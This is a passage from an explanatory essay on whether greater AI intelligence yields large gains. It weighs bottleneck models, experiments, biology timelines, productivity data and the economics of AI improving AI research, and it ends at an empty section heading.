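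Existing estimates of θ and the elasticity also reflect how people currently organise work. An engineering firm builds many prototypes when good simulations are expensive, and someone studying the firm would find that it can't do without them. If simulation became cheap and reliable, the firm might redesign the whole process and build only one. The two inputs would then be easier to substitute than the old data suggested. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could raise the elasticity over time by turning physical tasks into virtual ones. They treat this as a condition for unlimited gains and don't try to predict whether it will happen.

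### What if the tasks change?

Under Amdahl's law, if just 1% of a program's work has to run on one processor, 1,024 processors can make it only 91 times as fast. The law once led many computer scientists to doubt that machines with thousands of processors would be worth building. But Gustafson (1988) reported in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories ran a simulation of unstable fluid flow 1,016 times as fast as one processor could have.

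Gustafson explained that people with a bigger computer usually run a larger program, such as a more detailed simulation, rather than run the same program sooner. The added detail gives the extra processors more work, while the part that only one processor can do hardly grows, so its share of the total shrinks. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* shows that the two men's formulas are mathematically equivalent and that people had misunderstood what each one holds fixed, so Gustafson's argument did not refute Amdahl.

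The same distinction applies to intelligence. If a chemist wants the same result sooner, the 40 days of experiments set a firm limit. If the chemist wants to learn as much as possible in those 40 days, a better mind could choose more informative experiments and analyse the results more thoroughly, and that gain has no such simple limit. Bottleneck models are better for estimating how quickly people would finish today's projects than what they would attempt instead.

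New tools often create new tasks for people, such as deciding which of a million measurements deserve attention, and these tasks can also hold down the automation share. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work. If AI systems produced thousands of promising drug candidates, somebody would have to choose which ones to test. Unless AI made those choices too, the automation share could stay well below 100% for a long time.

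Jones's limit disappears at full automation, when progress depends only on how productive the machines are (bottom row of his table). Kording and Marinescu's ceiling remains even when AI does every intelligence task, because physical work is still needed. They assume that robots will not profitably replace people in that work, since robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. If that assumption fails, people would no longer be the bottleneck, but factories, materials and energy still could be.

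### Infinite productivity is not superintelligence

Jones describes an increase in machine productivity as an increase in "machine intelligence", but a machine can be infinitely productive at a task without being intelligent. A perfect calculator would multiply any two numbers instantly but could do nothing else. A superintelligence, by definition, could do a wide range of tasks. Jones's limits of 1.44 and 2.25 are for machines that take over no new human tasks, so they don't apply to a superintelligence.

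To use this model to estimate what a superintelligence could do, we would need to know how much of researchers' work is purely cognitive, and nobody has good figures for this. Kording and Marinescu note that about 60% of American workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. If AI could take over 60% of researchers' tasks, Jones's formula would limit progress to about 14 times today's rate. The limit would be much higher for a theoretical physicist and much lower for a field biologist.

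A superintelligence might also notice that a task is unnecessary. In both models, intelligence makes some tasks easier, but the others are still required. A good scientist sometimes removes a bottleneck by finding a way to answer the question with existing data. If greater intelligence made such discoveries more common, the models would underestimate its value.

They could also overestimate it, because Jones's model measures tasks in money, not calendar time. His laboratory can always get more of a slow task done by spending more, for example by hiring more technicians and testing more compounds at once. But if a drug trial has to follow patients for five years to find out whether they survive, doubling the budget would let it enrol more patients without producing the answer any sooner.

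## Can intelligence find ways around experiments, institutions and physical work?

Economic models of bottlenecks usually take the need for experiments, permits and physical work as given. Dario Amodei expects intelligence to reduce that need. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that shortages of other inputs will greatly limit powerful AI at first, but that it will gradually find ways around most of them. He applies this mainly to biology, his former research field.

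He has in mind "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell human technicians which experiments to run.

### Five limits and how they might loosen

Amodei lists five things that would limit such an AI, and suggests ways around some of them.

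| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting each other | Better measuring tools, though chaos remains |
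| Constraints from humans | Trial regulations, habits, governments | Improve the trial system, or set up places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. No discovery will let a signal travel faster than light, whereas animal experiments slow biology only until somebody finds a good substitute for the animals. Institutions are harder to classify, because a law-abiding AI could design a faster way to approve drugs, but a legislature would still have to adopt it. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked well but achieved much less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. Engineers already understood both technologies well, so better engineers would not have removed these obstacles.

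Waiting for official approvals could reduce a very capable AI's speed advantage more than people expect, because the AI would spend so little time on anything else. Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one when neither needed permission, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required it. Slow physical tests also made even an agent that chose experiments perfectly about 95 times slower. This result is less informative, because the simulation assumed that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one and that intelligence can't shorten it.

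### A century of biology in ten years, but not in one

Amodei roughly estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which other researchers use to make many smaller advances. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

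His case depends on the claim that biology is short of talent. The same few people often make several of the great discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of these discoveries also came years later than they could have, often from small projects that few people believed in.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene editor. A lack of cleverness explains only part of that delay. In 2005 researchers found that parts of the sequences matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria used them for defence. Far less viral DNA was on record in the 1980s, so even a genius would have had trouble making the connection. The same people may also keep succeeding because one great discovery makes it easier for a scientist to get money, equipment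 and good students for the next.

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year, but he is open to the idea that it could deliver a thousand years of it in five to ten years. These views are consistent if each discovery requires experiments done in sequence. If a major discovery needs five rounds of experiments, each round takes six months, and nobody can plan a round before seeing the results of the last, the discovery will take at least two and a half years, however clever the researchers are. But they could pursue a thousand discoveries at once and complete them all in that time, except those that build on earlier ones.

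Some readers think he makes this limit too firm. He doesn't estimate how many rounds a discovery needs. A better scientist might need two instead of five, or find a cell culture that gives an answer in a week, and together those improvements would cut 30 months to two weeks. Nobody can rule out such shortcuts, but researchers can learn whether cells in a dish predict what happens in patients only by comparing the two, and the patients may take years to respond.

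Clinical trials show how a better idea can shorten a physical process. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they work at all. A statistician's rule of thumb supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, each group in a trial needs about

n = 16 / d²

patients, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. A drug four times as effective needs 25. An AI that found much better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials, even if it had no influence over the regulator.

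Smaller trials are not always shorter. Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which by his count took nine months and he thinks could have taken two. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so nearly all of that time went on testing, manufacturing and approval. Drugs against ageing would be harder to test quickly because ageing takes decades. Amodei hopes for biological markers that would show early whether such a drug works, but researchers would first have to establish that the markers predict how long people live.

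### Thinking without new facts

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he writes that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Simulations can run quickly, but scientists have to test them against real cells, which live at their own speed. Kelly expects that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

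The scenario he ridicules begins with an AI that solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has them assemble into tiny machines within days. AlphaFold has since solved much of the protein folding problem, but this has not led to such machines.

Kelly accepts that such an AI would probably speed up science and would ask questions no human would ask. He and Amodei therefore disagree less than their tone suggests, since Amodei's geniuses do experiments as well as think. They disagree more sharply about whether a superintelligence could solve most of the remaining problems, which Kelly (2017) lists among five assumptions that have no evidence behind them. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence and imagination often matter more in science than IQ, and expects people to supply both. That expectation now looks wrong about persistence, given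 that the agents on the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours.

Clifford Sosin makes the argument more precisely in an essay that Noahpinion quotes. People have only "a thin scatter of facts about the world", he writes, and reasoning fills the gaps between them. This works very well in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but much less well in complex systems. A smarter reasoner fills the gaps faster but "doesn't produce new facts".

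Facts about the physical world have to come from observation or experiment, but reasoning affects how many new facts a problem requires. Suppose one of 1,000 components in a machine is faulty. An engineer who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If the equipment can test any group at once, an engineer who tests half of the remaining suspects each time will find the fault in ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. Planning makes about 490 tests unnecessary in this case, but it doesn't reduce the number if the equipment can test only one component at a time.

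AI models already differ in how much they learn from a few experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI agent had to work out how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent received the results of one heating experiment and could design four more. It also had a simulation of the material, but in some versions of the test the simulation left out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably with the missing physics. The Claude 5.5 models did so only at their highest reasoning setting. More reasoning therefore produced a better answer from the same number of experiments, but every model still needed experiments.

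### Three pictures of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made one of the boldest claims about how little data a great mind would need. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people live in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night they see stars brighten and dim, one each second. They treat each change as one bit of a picture, which contains

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits

and takes about a month and a half to arrive. Another picture follows ten years later, and then another. By the fifth, the physicists have worked out so much about the universe the pictures come from that they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

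Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and be taking it seriously, though it might still prefer Newton's simpler theory.

The third frame matters because it is the first that can reveal acceleration. Two frames show only how far the apple has moved. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are its positions in three frames and t is the time between frames, its acceleration is

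(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

For frames a tenth of a second apart and positions of 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres, this gives 980 centimetres per second squared, the usual acceleration of falling objects on Earth.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. Each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But twenty ideal bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits. A computer program that expresses the equations of general relativity might take up less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). By this count, a few frames contain more than enough information to pick out the theory.

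titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits say nothing about gravity. The mathematics of evidence shows why this matters. Seeing a frame changes the odds between two theories like this:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the frame under theory A / probability under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many frames the camera records.

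Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, so two apples should drift together. If nothing else disturbed them, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. On a webcam, both apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence that they don't attract each other to an observer who has never heard of the Earth. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

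The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are smaller still, and a webcam video of an apple does not show them. Astronomers confirmed Einstein's theory partly from a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the Sun's bending of starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

titotal also points out that the apple would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. That is correct, but it also gives Yudkowsky some support, because Einstein started from exactly this resemblance between gravity and acceleration. A superintelligence might well notice it and write down general relativity as one possibility among many. Having the right theory on a long list is very different from knowing that it is right, however, and an engineer who needs to steer a satellite can't use the whole list.

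The webcam is an artificial case, as titotal acknowledges. A real AI system can read about general relativity in an encyclopedia. But knowing the laws of physics doesn't always make it possible to calculate what they imply. To describe the exact quantum state of 28 electrons, the number in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom of table salt, on a grid with ten points in each of three directions, a computer would have to store

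10^(3 × 28) = 10^84

numbers, or about 10,000 for every atom in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The next table compares two standard methods. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the faster method and with the fourth power for the other. The starting times are illustrative.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
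|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The faster method often gets the band gap, a property that determines the colour of an LED, wrong by a factor of two. The more accurate one can be off by around 10%. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better. Until it did, making the material and measuring it would often be quicker than calculating.

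### What AlphaFold replaced and what it left slow

AlphaFold got around this kind of calculation. It predicts a protein's shape from patterns it learned from known protein shapes, instead of solving the equations for every atom. Working out a single shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold's developers have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Amodei calls this "a proof of principle", but notes that AlphaFold is a narrow tool in a narrow field.

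AlphaFold is very good evidence that AI can replace a slow physical step, but it could learn the patterns only because thousands of scientists had spent decades collecting examples. Nobody has a comparable collection for most questions in biology, such as what will happen to a patient who takes a new compound for ten years.

Finding a protein's shape is also only one step towards a drug. If it took one year of a twelve-year project, doing it instantly would make the project about 9% faster. Knowing the shape helps chemists design a molecule that sticks to the protein, but doesn't show whether blocking the protein will cure anyone.

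Early results from clinical trials fit this picture. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs discovered with AI's help that had completed trials. Of the 24 that had finished the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had finished the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, four succeeded, about the usual rate. AI seems to have become good at designing safe molecules sooner than at choosing which biological process to target. But with only ten drugs at the second stage, the true success rate there could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%.

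One later result is more encouraging. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, for which AI had helped find both the target and the molecule. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. A trial that small and short can't establish whether patients live longer, so Insilico still needed larger ones.

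Amodei would object, with some justification, that these drugs are a poor test of his prediction. It concerns AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new ways to measure things, and he says explicitly that he doesn't mean AI as a tool for analysing data or designing molecules. He also allows five to ten years after such AI appears. The results so far come from AI speeding up a few steps while people do the rest as before.

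Many of the remaining steps involve manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who were randomly divided into two groups. Both groups spent eight weeks in mid-2025 on the same five laboratory tasks, without human guidance. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759).

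### Little trace in the economy so far

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare what happened with what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, extra spending on data centres and their equipment had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards American output. The boom also came with a rise in share prices, which encouraged people to spend more and brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%. Furman warns that the model can understate such effects.

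These figures measure spending prompted by AI, not what AI accomplished. A data centre that never performed a useful calculation would have added just as much to GDP during its construction. Judging returns to intelligence requires looking at productivity, which Furman's calculation leaves out. He sees signs that AI has started to raise productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman made a rough estimate of AI's contribution to American productivity growth, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total. Furman guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point of that total.

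Other measures also suggest a small effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the recent improvement in productivity probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from adding equipment or working existing staff and machines harder. That measure rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%. A single year of such data is noisy, but it shows no sign of a hidden productivity boom.

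Studies of individual workers are more precise but go out of date faster. In late 2023 and again in 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. Earnings and hours had not changed measurably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. These workers were using chatbots that answered questions, not agents that can finish a day's programming on their own. The more recent Federal Reserve paper by Carollo and colleagues still finds small and mixed effects on jobs, but they did most of their analysis by June 2026, before the year's most famous AI discoveries.

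### Slow adoption, bottlenecks or missing abilities?

These modest effects could have three explanations, with different implications for returns to intelligence. If firms have hardly started using AI, the figures are weak evidence of what it can do. If firms use it fully but shortages of other inputs hold them back, more intelligence would add little until those shortages eased. If AI still can't do important parts of the work, more intelligence might add a great deal.

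The evidence for slow adoption is good. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all. In his July remarks, Furman estimated that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and were getting large gains. Most of the others had not used it on a serious scale, and some had become less productive for now because they were paying people to experiment with AI before it produced anything. Large gains at a few firms can be hard to see in the average. If a tenth of the economy became 20% more productive and the rest didn't change, average productivity would rise by only 2%, and losses at the experimenting firms would reduce that gain.

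Furman thinks people use only a small part of what existing models can do, so he expects gains even if the models stop improving. But he expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to only about 2.5%, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, output per hour would be 28% higher with 2.5% annual growth, compared with 16% higher with 1.5% and 159% higher with 10%.

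Bottlenecks are easier to see in some occupations than in national statistics. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that people had expected AI to make radiologists useless because it can read scans. He said hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can handle many more images with AI. AI has sped up one part of the job, which makes the person who does the rest more valuable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Noahpinion quotes, blames governance and other "frictions" for AI's slow effect on the whole economy.

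A test by Epoch AI helps separate missing abilities from the other explanations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. The tasks were computer work for an organisation keen to use AI, so neither slow adoption nor a shortage of laboratories could explain a failure. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

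A score of 82% may be worth much less than 82% of an employee's work if a person has to redo the report to find out which parts are wrong. These results come from one small organisation, but they show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still lack abilities that ordinary research needs. Better models might gain those abilities. The 17-point gap between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks suggests that such an index doesn't capture everything employers need.

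The explanations also overlap. A firm may put off adopting AI because the models make too many mistakes, or because it can't use faster analysis until it has more laboratory space. Slow adoption is probably the most important of the three for the economy up to mid-2026, because AI can't do much for firms that don't use it. It's still unclear how large the gains will be once they do. Few firms have used AI intensively enough, for long enough, to show which bottleneck would limit them next.

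### What AI could add even if intelligence tops out

Even if Chollet is right that people are close to the limit of intelligence, firms could add AI workers by building data centres. Noah Smith expects robots with better batteries to do physical jobs. A robot's intelligence doesn't have to fit inside it, so a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant. Smith compares the result to another industrial revolution, in which each person works with many intelligent machines.

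This argument is strong because it requires no abilities beyond those people already have. But the supply of factories, metals and electricity would still limit how quickly the number of robots could grow.

Smith next points to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, fully knows how the company does it. The skill consists of countless small tricks, and each employee knows different ones, which makes it almost impossible for a rival to steal. Chinese companies likewise spent four decades learning to separate rare earth metals cheaply, and Western firms can't copy them quickly.

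AI might shorten that process. A refinery could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI could then combine all the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the results. Smith imagines firms improving any production process five times as fast as they do today.

The fivefold figure comes only from a thought experiment, and the method depends on the same inputs that limit other physical work. Trying a change in a refinery takes time and may spoil a batch. Workers might object to glasses that record everything they do, particularly if the recordings could help replace them. A Western refinery also couldn't record the tricks of its Chinese rivals. It would have to rediscover them, though it would have more data and faster analysis than the Chinese firms had when they started. That could plausibly take much less than four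 decades, but nobody has shown how much less.

Smith's most ambitious idea is that of "cloud laws", patterns that AI can use but people can't put into words. His main example is human language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer write like a person. Language models can now write that way, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether turbulence, plasma or the behaviour of economies might also follow cloud laws. He argues that people couldn't overcome this limit by working in groups, even with good computers, because they have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to each other.

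DeepMind's hurricane forecasts fit this idea, but weather and language, unlike most of Smith's other examples, already had plenty of data for training a model. People had written trillions of words, and weather stations and satellites had recorded the atmosphere for decades. Economists have reliable records of only a few dozen recessions in any one country, and can't cause more to get more data. If economies follow a cloud law, AI might need data collected over a very long time to learn it.

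## Would AI that improves AI outrun diminishing returns?

AI research takes place mostly on computers, so it avoids many of the delays that slow biology and manufacturing. A better AI system can also help design the next one, whereas a better drug seldom helps anyone discover the next drug. I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that once a machine could outthink any person, it would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

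Diminishing returns alone don't rule out AI that improves AI at an accelerating rate. Suppose each doubling of an AI's abilities takes 50% more research than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling also takes 50% longer. But if the AI does the research, and doubling its abilities doubles how much it can do, each doubling takes only three-quarters as long as the last, because research capacity grows faster than the amount of research needed.

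### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calls the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better an AI becomes by spending its thinking on improving itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one in the next round, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

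The chain reaction grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round returns.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", gains rise only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that uses a million units of thinking to improve itself gains 6 units, and adding those 6 to the effort raises the total gain to only about 6.000003. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, as earlier technologies did. In an "explosion", an AI quickly buys or designs itself a larger and faster mind, then uses that mind to find the next improvement.

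He favours the explosion partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so human history understates what reinvestment can do. The second point is sound, but the evolutionary evidence is weak because engineers may find the next improvement much harder or easier than evolution would have.

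The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the key assumption a "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the tenth is 2.6 times as intelligent as the original, and intelligence keeps growing without limit. If each generation's improvement is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

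### The condition for speeding up

Economists have turned this question into a condition that researchers can try to measure. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the AI's efficiency then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

To double efficiency once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

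2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, this is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table follows four doublings, the first of which takes a year.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Research needed, r = 1.2 | Time, r = 1.2 | Research needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| Second | 2 | 1.8 | 10.7 months | 2.7 | 16.2 months |
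| Third | 4 | 3.2 | 9.5 months | 7.2 | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 5.7 | 8.5 months | 19.5 | 29.3 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With r at 1.2, the AI becomes 16 times as efficient in about three and a half years. With r at 0.7, the same gain takes more than six and a half years, and later gains come ever more slowly. A value below 1 would rule out an explosion, but self-improvement could still bring large gains.

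With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only a little over nine years. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall below 1 at some point, but the model can't be used to predict whether that happens after two doublings or after fifty.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

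His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, which gives an r of roughly 5. Progress would have accelerated sharply if every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the industry's research, but a faster chip doesn't create another engineer or another factory. AI research could differ because a better AI can replace the engineer, though it still doesn't create another factory. Bloom's figures count spending on equipment as well as people,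 so the return to extra researchers alone would have been lower than 5.

Thorstad's better argument is that a few years of fast growth can't show that growth will stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, as an intelligence explosion requires. In 1960, a study fitted a curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

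Estimates of r for AI itself are higher than Thorstad's examples might suggest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after about a year and a half.

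The ranges around these estimates are wide, though. Only one of the three lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Some of what looks like a return to better ideas may have come from bigger computers, so r could be lower once computing power stops growing. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

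Automation could still bring a large one-off increase in research even if r is below 1. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens per task on tasks that allow up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

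### Too few computers for the experiments

Twenty million researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments, which in AI often involve training a model to see whether a new method works. If more researchers can do little to make up for a shortage of experiments, most of the additional researchers would be waiting for computer time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of computing and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means the two are easy to swap. When they changed one assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible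 in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they are based on different quantities. The 2.58 is based on raw computing, whose price fell steeply while companies bought vastly more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing can replace staff. The −0.10 is based on experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies paid the higher price instead of using more staff, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

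If −0.10 is closer to the true value, self-improvement on a fixed stock of computers would stall unless each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The right figure depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If researchers could learn from tests a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, but a one-off gain like that would not remove the bottleneck. They would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests as models grew, and perhaps AI could help.

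The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and only one figure for the split between research and training, from OpenAI in 2024, which they applied to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, but that number is one of the two quantities whose relationship they wanted to measure.

### Getting more from each experiment

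If experiments are scarce, a researcher who chooses them well can do more with the same computers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and gave each model up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code in every run, so the model's programming skill could not decide the outcome.

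Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems with the same coding AI and under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 hours would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

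The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The two trends can both be right. Suppose an expert's solution is worth 90 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, and a model is always 10 points ahead. The model reaches 100 points in half the time, so its efficiency score is 2, but its final result is only 10% better. When progress on a problem has slowed, a slightly better researcher needs much less computing to reach the same result, but ends with only a slightly better one.

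Both measures matter for self-improvement. The saving in computing directly eases the bottleneck, because doubling the saving is like running the same chips for twice as long, and the next generation of AI depends on how good the final methods are. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores. A company that has to train a large model for weeks to test an idea would get far fewer chances to learn from its results.

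### Cheaper thinking and broader thinking

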